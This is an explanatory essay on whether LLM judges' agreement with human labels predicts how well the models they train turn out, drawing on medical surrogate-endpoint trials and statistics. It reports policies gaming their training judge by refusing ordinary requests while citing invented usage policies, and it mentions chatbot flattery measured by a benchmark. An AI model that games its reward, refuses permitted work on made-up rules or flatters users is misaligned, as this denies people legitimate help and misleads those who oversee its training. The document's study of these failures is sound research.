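# Does a judge's agreement with humans predict how aligned the trained model will be?

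## What judge-human agreement measures and what it is asked to predict

Judge-human agreement is the share of items on which an automated judge gives the same verdict as a human labeller. A judge is any model that scores or compares a language model's outputs in place of a person. Some judges are reward models, which are trained to output one number for each answer. Others are ordinary language models that follow written instructions. Developers use judges to measure finished models and to train new ones. In training, the policy (the model being trained) writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

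A training run needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers check the judge against human labels on a sample, anywhere from under a hundred items to a few thousand, and then use it alone. They trust the judge on the basis of its agreement with those labels. But agreement measures the judge, and developers care about how the policy will behave. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examined the link between the two, which had received little study even though accuracy on human-labelled pairs was already the usual measure of reward models.

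Using judge-human agreement to predict a trained model's alignment is like using a surrogate endpoint in medicine, which is a measure that replaces the outcome of interest because it is cheaper or quicker to obtain. For example, a trial might record cholesterol instead of deaths from heart disease. Some drugs have improved the surrogate but failed to help patients, or harmed them, so medical statisticians developed ways to test a surrogate before relying on it. The same tests apply to judge-human agreement, once researchers know what agreement measures and where in training it is used.

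### From human labels to a released model

Most judges that train models do so within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method in three steps, and the classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. OpenAI started with a language model it had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using about 10,000 example answers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Comparison works well here because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one.

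The developers next train a reward model to reproduce the labels. The usual form, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out along with the training objective that follows it, is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given prompt x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

R is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the predicted probability that people prefer either one is 50%. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts R to make these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

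A prompted judge skips this step. The developer gives a language model instructions, the prompt, and one or two answers, and the model returns a verdict. Increasingly, the instructions include a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The human labels no longer shape the judge directly and serve only to check it.

Then comes the optimisation. The policy answers prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the judge scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

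average of R(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is calculated by taking the policy's own answers, finding how many times more probable each is under the policy than under the reference, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. For an answer that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference did, the logarithm is about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to raise the judge's score.

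Some recent experiments omit the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set β to zero because the penalty did not improve their results, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training with no effective KL penalty. Both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it raises the probability of answers that score above the mean. Without the penalty, no term in the objective pulls the policy back toward the kind of answer on which the judge was checked.

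Best-of-N uses the same judge without changing the model. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The judge can only choose among answers the model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can make once-rare answers common. Agreement with humans may therefore predict results better for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that scores reward models by accuracy, reports that its scores are a good guide to best-of-N performance, but that high scores are necessary and not sufficient for success in RLHF.

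Finally, the developer releases the policy. In practice, most developers repeat these steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the evaluation prompts, so several judges usually influence a released model. A single pass with a single judge is a simplification, but it gives the question "does this judge train a better model?" a definite answer.

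### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. For reward models, the items are pairs of answers and the measure is called accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the proportion of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, which treats the human ranking (or, in some datasets, an AI ranking) as correct.

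Raw agreement has a well-known defect. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything will agree with a careful human 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both raters kept their own overall rates of "yes" and "no" but gave verdicts without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that accepts everything scores 0.

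*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattery or posing as a human. It uses the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether a response broke a given rule. To check the judge, six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one. This gave 180 comparisons between the judge and a human, and the two agreed on 156 of them (86.7%). The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.71. Together, these figures imply that about 97 agreements (54%) would be expected by chance. The judge therefore had 59 more agreements than expected by chance, out of a possible 83, and 59/83 is 0.71. The two people who labelled each response agreed with each other on 88.9% of the 90 responses, for a kappa of 0.76.

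Chance agreement differs between datasets, so raw agreement rates from different studies are not directly comparable. The grading judge in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of rubric items. That rate is higher than the *Eudaimonia* judge's, but the kappa is lower, at 0.69, because one verdict was more common in *BLUEX v2*, which made chance agreement higher. When raters choose between pairs of answers in random order, each picks the left-hand answer about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. For example, a reward model with 75% accuracy has a kappa of 0.5.

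Some studies instead report correlation, which a constant offset doesn't affect. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95 and its kappa only 0.45. The low kappa is a useful warning for someone who wants to know what fraction of answers is acceptable, but the offset is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean from each score. The choice of agreement statistic therefore depends on what the judge is for, and most of these statistics come from people who wanted to grade models rather than train them.

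The usual benchmark for a judge's kappa is the kappa between two humans. If two competent people with the same rubric reach only 0.76, then some items have no verdict that everyone would accept, and a judge that matched one of these people perfectly would be reproducing that person's quirks. The comparison also accounts for kappa's dependence on chance agreement, because the judge and the humans rate the same items with the same mix of verdicts. *BLUEX v2* calls its human-human kappa of 0.82 the practical ceiling. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) accepts its judges because their kappas with the human consensus (0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three scales) lie within the range that pairs of its five experts reached with each other. That test is a little generous, because a consensus of five is less noisy than any one expert, so the judges had an easier target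 than the experts had. Against single experts, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If each person departs from the consensus at random on 10% of yes/no items, two people will agree with each other 82% of the time, while a judge that always gives the consensus verdict will agree with each of them 90% of the time. Han and colleagues tested 54 language models as judges of answer accuracy, with a human-human kappa of 0.801 as the baseline, and classed four of them as more consistent with the human raters than the raters were with one another.

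An agreement figure is specific to the combination of judge, rubric and items. Huang and colleagues ran a second study with 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules, and the same judge's kappa was 0.65, against 0.73 between humans. On the rule about flattery, the judge agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. A pooled figure would hide that gap, which matters because training might amplify flattery. Agreement can drop further when the type of item changes. Across ten studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, the median kappa between judges and experts was 0.78. One of the judges it covers had a kappa of 0.78 when checking ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had deliberately altered.

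### The treatment, the surrogate and the true endpoint

In the language of clinical trials, the treatment is replacing judge A with judge B while keeping the starting model, prompts, algorithm and number of training steps fixed. The surrogate is the difference between B's and A's agreement with humans, and the true endpoint is the trained policy's behaviour. Developers usually select judges in the hope that if B agrees with humans more than A does, the policy trained on B will behave better.

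*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* comes close to this design. It uses twelve candidate judges and one training algorithm, and scores the resulting policies on tasks that do not overlap with those used to measure agreement.

Replacing judge A with judge B can change how strongly training optimises the reward, as well as which answers it favours, even when every training setting stays the same. Suppose B ranks answers exactly as A does but spreads its scores twice as widely. In the objective above, doubling R has the same effect as halving β, so B's policy will move further from the reference. Standardising scores within each prompt, as GRPO does, removes this particular problem.

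Doctors measure cholesterol in the patient after the patient has taken the drug, but developers measure agreement on the judge before training starts, using answers written by other models or an earlier version of the policy. If the trained model is the patient in this analogy, agreement is a property of the treatment, more like a laboratory assay of a drug's potency than a blood test.

When Liu and colleagues trained policies on judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the policies improved for a while by the standard of a stronger judge and then got worse. The training judges' agreement figures had been measured beforehand on a fixed test set, so they did not change during the decline and could not be used to decide when to stop training. On-policy accuracy, the judge's accuracy on answers sampled from the policy as it trains, would better reflect what is happening during a run,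 but it requires fresh labels during training and few agreement studies report it.

People often confuse agreement with another surrogate, the score the judge gives the trained policy. Like a biomarker, this score is measured after treatment, on the policy's own answers. Agreement on old answers doesn't establish that the judge's scores on new ones are reliable, because training optimized the new answers for that judge's score. People who confuse the two usually infer that if the judge agrees with humans 87% of the time and rates the new model highly, humans would rate it highly too. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the training judge's score kept climbing while the stronger judge's score fell.

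Scores from different judges are also not on a common scale. When Huang and colleagues had two judges check the same responses for tactics that prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3%. If judge A scores the policy trained with A, and judge B scores the policy trained with B, a difference between the scores could come from the judges as well as the policies.

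### What could count as the true endpoint

"How the policy behaves" is too broad to measure, so every study picks something narrower.

Human preference for the final policy is the most direct endpoint. People compare answers from the two policies without knowing which is which, and the result is the share of comparisons that each policy wins. InstructGPT is known for a result of this kind, in which people preferred its answers to those of much larger models without the training. The measure misses whatever raters cannot see, such as an error in a field they do not know or the effect of months of use. It also favors answers that please raters, and Huang and colleagues built their benchmark partly because flattery and claims of special understanding reliably win approval. Few research groups can afford human comparisons of a dozen trained policies.

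Most experiments on judges therefore use a gold judge, a stronger model that stands in for human judgement. Liu and colleagues used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to label the training data for smaller judges, and later to score the policies trained with those judges. This keeps the experiment clean, because agreement and the final policy score are measured against the same standard, but it also hides the gold judge's errors. Some policies learned to refuse a request, cite an invented usage policy against it, and add a note declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge scored these answers very highly. So did GPT-4.1, the default judge on a public benchmark. On that benchmark, one such policy, built on a small 8-billion-parameter model, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against the baseline model.

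A gold judge is safer when it has little in common with the judge under test. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3 models as training judges, so they chose a gold judge from outside that family. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also grades its policies with gpt-oss-120b, but one of its two training judges is the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and two models from one family may well make the same mistakes.

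Task benchmarks with answer keys, such as those for mathematics or programming, don't need a judge. They test whether the policy can complete a task, but measure little of its tone, honesty or restraint. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so an answer key leaves out most of what the judge was used to train. Benchmarks that cover open-ended advice, such as the medical, financial and legal tasks in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, need a gold judge to mark the answers.

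The remaining option is to count misbehaviour directly. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang and colleagues do this with 3,147 checks on 26 models, and their results show how much the choice of endpoint can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat Grok 4.7 on a general capability index, yet they broke the rules on 28.6% and 19.2% of checks, against 13.8% for Grok 4.7. This kind of count misses any fault not on its list of checks. It also depends on the setting. Grok 4.7's rate was 20.1% on longer conversations, where each check covers several replies. Huang and colleagues also say that they measure precursors of harm, not harm itself.

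Misbehaviour and informed human preference seem the most relevant endpoints for alignment, but there is by far the most data on the gold judge. Anyone who claims that agreement predicts alignment should specify which endpoint they mean, since switching judges could improve one and worsen another.

### Four levels at which a judge can be valid

People who call a judge "validated" may mean quite different things. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) separates four levels of claim. It considers teams that build products on language models and want to know whether a change that scores better in offline tests will also do better with users. The surrogate in that paper is the judge's score rather than its agreement with people, but the four levels also apply to policy training.

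| Level | Unit | What the claim says about a judge | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | one answer | its verdict matches a person's | agreement or kappa on labelled answers |
| Cross-system | one model | it ranks a set of models as people would | judge's ranking beside a human ranking |
| Within one experiment | one user, prompt or answer | the surrogate tracks or accounts for the outcome among these units | surrogate and outcome measured on the same units |
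| Across experiments | one judge swap | the difference in the surrogate predicts the difference in the outcome | many swaps, with both differences measured in each |

A judge's ability to rank models reliably is weak evidence that it would work well for training. When Huang and colleagues compared three judges from three companies, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on only 74% to 86% of responses, yet they ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Each model's rank was based on thousands of checks, so many individual disagreements cancelled out in the average, and the models were also far apart in quality. GRPO requires the judge to distinguish between eight answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, which is harder.

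The two lower rows of the table correspond to what medical statisticians call individual-level and trial-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves that neither implies the other. For example, a surrogate can account for the outcome perfectly within every experiment and still be useless for predicting which new treatment will help. Someone choosing between two judges needs trial-level surrogacy, because the choice of judge is itself a new treatment whose effect they need to predict.

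Agreement studies address the output level. This is true of the 86.7% figure in *Eudaimonia*, the 54 judges that Han and colleagues compared, and the ten kappas in the health-care review. That level suits the studies' usual aim, which is to show that a judge can grade answers in place of a person. The problem arises when a developer uses such a figure to predict the results of training.

The habit is understandable because the alternatives take much more work. The *Eudaimonia* figure needed only six people with 30 responses each. One data point at the trial level takes two complete training runs, one for each judge, plus an evaluation of both policies. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, one full-length run with a reasoning judge used eight GPU nodes for about five days.

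## How surrogate endpoints have failed and succeeded in medicine

A trial that counts deaths can need thousands of patients and several years, while a heart monitor or a blood test gives a result within weeks. For some drugs, researchers later also ran the long trial, so we can compare what the surrogate predicted with what happened to the patients.

### Heartbeats, cholesterol and bone

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Doctors were soon giving the drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

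In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers compared these drugs with a placebo, using a design that favoured the drugs. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, they first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those in whom at least one drug suppressed the arrhythmia by 80–90%. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who went on to take a drug in the main comparison.

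According to NEJM Clinician's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, the condition the drugs suppressed (43 deaths on the drugs, 16 on placebo). Non-fatal problems such as heart failure and new heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching the surviving patients would have had little warning.

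The drug torcetrapib failed on a larger scale. HDL cholesterol is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. NEJM Clinician reported that researchers in the ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk, 82% of them with cardiovascular disease and the rest with diabetes. Everyone took the statin atorvastatin, which lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib.

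After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, from 49 to roughly 84 mg/dL, and LDL had fallen by 25%. Although both changes should have helped, these patients had a 25% higher risk of a major cardiovascular event than patients on atorvastatin alone, and a 58% higher risk of death. The trial was meant to follow patients for four and a half years but ended after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

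The investigators could not settle on a cause. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, but patients with larger rises had lower mortality, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body keep salt and lose potassium. Patients whose potassium fell by more than the median amount had a higher risk of death, but the investigators ran that analysis only after seeing the results. They also could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful.

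Low bone density predicts fractures, and sodium fluoride stimulates bone growth. In the fluoride trial, which was much smaller, researchers randomised 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. All the women also received calcium. After four years, median bone density in the fluoride group had risen by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone compared with the placebo group. Yet the two groups had similar numbers of new spinal fractures (163 with fluoride and 136 with placebo), and the fluoride group had three times as many fractures elsewhere (72 against 24). Only 135 women completed the trial, so these numbers are rough. But Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed the fluoride trials together in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* and similarly found that fluoride raises spinal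 bone density without preventing spinal fractures, and that higher doses increase the risk of other fractures.

These trials had bad outcomes even though their surrogate endpoints improved greatly, with HDL rising by 72% and bone density by 35%.

### A cancer drug that delayed progression

Cancer researchers often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. In the E2100 trial, 722 patients with advanced breast cancer took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, alone or with bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this use in 2008 based on the improvement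 in progression-free survival. Later trials found smaller improvements in progression-free survival and still no clear gain in overall survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011.

Progression-free survival can also understate a drug's benefit. Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that block signals restraining the immune system, and their benefits can appear late. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 randomised trials of these drugs, in which the effect on progression-free survival had a correlation of only 0.42 with the effect on overall survival (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). For tumour shrinkage, the correlation was 0.57. A researcher who relied on either measure could reject a drug that lengthens life.

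This happened even though patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours don't. That association among patients within a trial had led people to assume that tumour shrinkage was a valid surrogate. The case is an example of the gap between individual-level and trial-level surrogacy.

Even when a surrogate endpoint correctly shows that a treatment helps, it may overstate how much. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes a comparison of 185 trials from leading medical journals. Researchers reported positive results in 62% of the trials with surrogate endpoints, compared with 37% of those that measured final outcomes. Treatment effects on surrogates were also 28% to 48% larger on average. The two groups of trials tested different treatments, so some of the gap may have other causes.

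### Why the surrogate and the outcome came apart

The standard account of these failures comes from Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, two biostatisticians, in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). It comes down to three explanations:

- **The surrogate is off the causal path.** It predicts the outcome without causing it. Grey hair predicts death quite well, but dyeing it doesn't add any years.
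- **The disease has other paths to the outcome.** The surrogate does cause some of the harm, and the treatment blocks that route, but the disease reaches the patient by other routes that the treatment leaves open.
- **The treatment has effects of its own.** It changes the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate, for better or worse.

The first two explanations can account for a drug that fails to help, but they can't easily account for one that kills people. If a drug only changes a number that has no influence on survival, survival should stay the same. So when patients do worse, the most likely reason is that the drug has other effects that harm them, though the change in the surrogate could also be harmful itself. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for any case where the surrogate improves but the outcome gets worse.

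By this reasoning, the drugs tested in CAST belong with the treatments that have effects of their own. The investigators described the mechanism as unknown, but the deaths they did not attribute to arrhythmia offer a clue. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo, although new heart attacks were no more common on the drugs. The drugs may have left damaged hearts less able to survive another attack. Fluoride belongs in the same group. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, and bone that grows under fluoride may be weaker than normal bone with the same amount of mineral.

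Bevacizumab fits the explanation about other paths, because it slowed tumours for a while but survival also depends on how the cancer behaves once it starts growing again. In E2100, median survival was about 19 months longer than median time to progression for patients on chemotherapy alone, and about 15 months longer for those who also took bevacizumab. The drug delayed progression, but patients seem to have lost most of the extra time afterwards.

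Torcetrapib is harder to classify. The extra deaths probably came from effects of the drug unrelated to HDL, but those effects don't fully explain why it had no benefit. In an editorial on the ILLUMINATE results, Rader points to imaging trials in which torcetrapib did not slow the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, even though it raised HDL. Another CETP blocker, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by 30–40% in a trial of almost 16,000 patients, with few of torcetrapib's side effects, and did not reduce cardiovascular events either. The best single label is therefore that HDL is off the causal path, with torcetrapib's toxicity making the outcome worse.

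These assignments are less certain than the trial results. Researchers took much longer to find good explanations for the failures than to establish that the surrogates had failed, and they still have no good explanation for some.

### HIV and viral load

Viral load is the amount of HIV's genetic material in a patient's blood. HIV eventually destroys the immune system by copying itself, and antiretroviral drugs lower viral load by stopping that copying. This puts viral load on the main causal path from infection to AIDS. But the argument for suppressing extra heartbeats had also sounded convincing, and regulators wanted evidence as well as a good argument.

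In July 1997 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether an HIV drug could win full approval on viral load alone. Scientists from companies, universities and government had by then analysed trials with more than 5,000 patients. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) reports that patients with larger early falls in viral load had lower risks of disease progression and death. This held across different starting viral loads, immune-cell counts, previous treatments and drug regimens. The advisers agreed to the change. Seachrist reported from the meeting that their chair, Scott Hammer, called the data "extraordinarily strong" but still insisted on follow-up studies after approval.

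The FDA allowed a fall in viral load over 24 weeks to support a provisional, accelerated approval, but required evidence that suppression lasted at least 48 weeks for full approval. The advisers also wanted to see consistent changes in the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, as a check on the viral load results.

In an observational study of combination therapy, treated patients developed AIDS at about a fifth of the rate of untreated patients. When the researchers adjusted for each patient's latest viral load and CD4 count, the relative rate rose from 0.20 to 0.81, so most of the difference disappeared. This is what we would expect if the drugs work through those two measures, but the estimate was uncertain enough to allow other conclusions.

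The other analysis drew on 16 randomised trials with 13,045 patients, of whom 3,146 had both viral load and CD4 measurements after 24 weeks. Each tenfold fall in viral load was associated with a 51% lower risk of AIDS or death. When the researchers compared whole treatments, those that lowered viral load more also tended to prevent more illness. But the same difference in viral load between two treatments could accompany a large or small difference in illness and death, so even this surrogate was a better guide to whether a drug worked than to how well it worked.

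The evidence covered antiretroviral drugs, and the 16 trials covered only one class of them, nucleoside analogues. Viral load also misses some things that matter to patients. *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in AIDS clinical trials* (Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues, 2001) mentions toxic effects and multidrug resistance, which uses up a patient's future treatment options. A company that relied on viral load would still have to measure both separately.

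### Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

Blood pressure probably has the strongest record of any surrogate endpoint. In 2016, Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants and found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure was associated with 20% fewer major cardiovascular events and 13% fewer deaths.

The variety of drugs in such trials matters as much as the number of patients. Diuretics make the body lose salt and water, beta blockers slow the heart, and calcium channel blockers relax the arteries, but all of them lower blood pressure. If the benefit had come from a side effect of one class, drugs with a different mechanism would not have produced it too. The FDA also stresses the range of medications when it uses blood pressure as its example of a well-tested surrogate.

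A validated surrogate such as blood pressure can still mislead about a particular class of drugs. In the ALLHAT trial, patients taking doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels, had systolic pressure only two or three points higher than patients taking a diuretic. But they developed heart failure about twice as often, more than the difference in blood pressure would predict, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

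LDL cholesterol became accepted as a surrogate endpoint mainly through statin trials. In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled individual patient data from 26 of these trials, with about 170,000 participants. Each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL lowered the rate of major vascular events by about a fifth and deaths from any cause by 10%. Later drugs that lower LDL by other mechanisms have also reduced cardiovascular events.

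However, torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, but its users had more heart attacks. Hormone replacement therapy after menopause also lowers cholesterol, but women taking oestrogen and progestin in a large placebo-controlled trial had more cardiac events. So LDL is a good surrogate for drugs that have few other important effects on the heart, but nobody knows in advance whether a new type of drug meets that condition.

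DeMets and colleagues therefore treat validation as specific to a drug or class of drugs, and warn that it may not hold even for another drug in the same class. Weir and Taylor describe a widely used ranking of evidence that includes the same idea. Biological plausibility ranks lowest, followed by an association between surrogate and outcome in groups of people or individual patients. The highest level requires randomised trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome, and those trials should involve the same disease and class of treatment. Plausibility and association supported HDL, bone density and the suppression of extra heartbeats, but only viral load, blood pressure and LDL also had a body of randomised evidence.

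### The same failures with a judge

The table applies the three explanations to a developer who replaces judge A with judge B because B agrees with humans more often.

| Explanation | Medical case | Form it would take when a policy is trained on a judge |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is off the causal path | HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib | B gains its extra agreement on items that have no bearing on training, such as easy pairs written by two very different models. It ranks the policy's own answers no better than A does, so the two policies turn out much the same. |
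| There are other paths to the outcome | Progression-free survival and bevacizumab | B does rank the policy's answers better, but the bad behaviour arises where its verdicts don't reach. For example, B scores single replies, and the policy misbehaves in long conversations. |
| The treatment has effects of its own | Heartbeats and the CAST drugs; bone density and fluoride | B has a new quirk, such as high scores for confident refusals. The quirk is too rare in the test set to lower agreement, and training makes the favoured behaviour common. |

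The last row is the most worrying because it is the only case where a better surrogate can come with a worse model. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour when the models they trained learned to refuse requests by citing invented usage policies. An ordinary test set would contain few such answers, so a judge could reward them highly and still show excellent agreement with humans.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to search. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that the judge scores highly, on every prompt and throughout training. A drug like flecainide has the same chemistry whatever the heart monitor shows, and any damage it also does to the heart is accidental. The closest thing to a search in these trials was the opening stage of CAST, when doctors tried a handful of drugs on each patient until one suppressed the arrhythmia.

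Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one answer in a hundred. On a random sample of answers, that flaw barely affects the agreement figure. But if the model writes 16 independent answers to a prompt, there is a 15% chance that at least one of them exploits the flaw, and with 64 answers the chance is 47%. Best-of-N only selects among these answers, while reinforcement learning also makes the ones that exploit the flaw more common in the next round, where the judge rewards them again. Experiments on overoptimisation measure the size of this effect. The medical record therefore probably understates the danger from a judge's flaws, at least when training is long.

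A developer can run a milder search before training by trying many judges, or many versions of a prompt, and keeping the one with the highest agreement on the same few hundred labels. Some of its lead over the others will then be due to luck.

In other respects, developers are better placed than doctors to test a surrogate. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people and lasted a year and a half, and some of them died because of the drug. A training run can take only days, and a developer can delete a bad model before anyone uses it. Blood pressure became a trusted surrogate through many randomised comparisons of quite different treatments, and developers can gather the same kind of evidence for judges, at least with small models.

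A validation result for judges may not stay useful for as long as one for drugs. Doctors still prescribe diuretics that are more than sixty years old, whereas developers replace judges within months. No one has worked out what counts as a class of judges, either. A relationship between agreement and policy behaviour found in reward models might not hold for prompted judges that reason before giving a verdict, just as the record of progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint in chemotherapy trials was a poor guide to how well it would work for checkpoint inhibitors.

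## Testing agreement on a single comparison of two judges

A developer who trains one policy on judge A and another on judge B has run a small two-arm trial. Medical statisticians first validated surrogates on single trials like this. To apply their methods here, a researcher would only need to replace patients with prompts as the units, and record for each prompt whether the judge agreed with the human label and how good the trained policy's answer was.

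### Prentice's definition and criteria

The first formal definition came from the biostatistician Ross Prentice. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure on which a test for a treatment effect is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. Write Z for the treatment (judge A or judge B), S for the surrogate (agreement) and T for the true endpoint (the quality of the policy's answers). The notation f(T | Z) means the distribution of T among units with a given Z. The definition is then:

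f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, replacing A with B leaves agreement unchanged exactly when it leaves quality unchanged. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out Prentice's conditions as four criteria that a researcher can test on data:

- Effect on the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The policies trained on A and B differ in quality.
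- Effect on the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). A and B differ in agreement.
- Link: f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The quality of answers differs between prompts where the judge agrees with people and prompts where it doesn't.
- Full capture: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). Among prompts with the same agreement, it makes no difference to quality which judge trained the policy.

Full capture does most of the work. The distribution of quality under either judge is an average over the levels of agreement:

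f(T | Z) = Σₛ f(T | S = s, Z) · f(S = s | Z)

Under full capture, the first factor no longer depends on the judge. Replacing A with B can then change quality only by changing agreement.

The converse, that a change in agreement implies a change in quality, is less certain. The link criterion guarantees it when the surrogate has two levels, but not when it has more. Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial example with three levels, in which a treatment moves patients out of the middle level in both directions, reducing the share there from 60% to 20%. The gains and losses cancel, so 56% of patients in each arm have the outcome. Prentice ruled out such cases with an extra assumption that he thought would usually be harmless.

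Full capture is hard to meet because it rules out any other route from treatment to outcome. Prentice points out that tumour shrinkage can stand in for survival only if the drugs being compared don't differ in life-threatening side effects. He also considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer in place of death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis had the same risk whether or not they had been screened.

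A new judge rarely differs from the old one only in its agreement with humans. It may also prefer longer answers, spread its scores more widely or make mistakes on different topics. If any of these differences affects the policy, agreement does not fully capture the effect of changing judges. For this reason Prentice, like DeMets and colleagues, tied a surrogate's validity to the particular treatments being compared.

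To establish full capture, researchers must also show that an effect is zero, which no finite sample can do. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon in 190 patients who were losing their sight. The surrogate was losing two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing three lines by one year. Interferon was harmful, multiplying the odds of the true endpoint by 1.93. After adjustment for the surrogate, the odds ratio was 1.44, a remaining effect that chance could easily explain (P = 0.34). The data are therefore consistent with both full capture and a large remaining effect. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) write in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that the criteria can invalidate a poor surrogate but never truly validate a good one.

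### The proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate) / (unadjusted effect)

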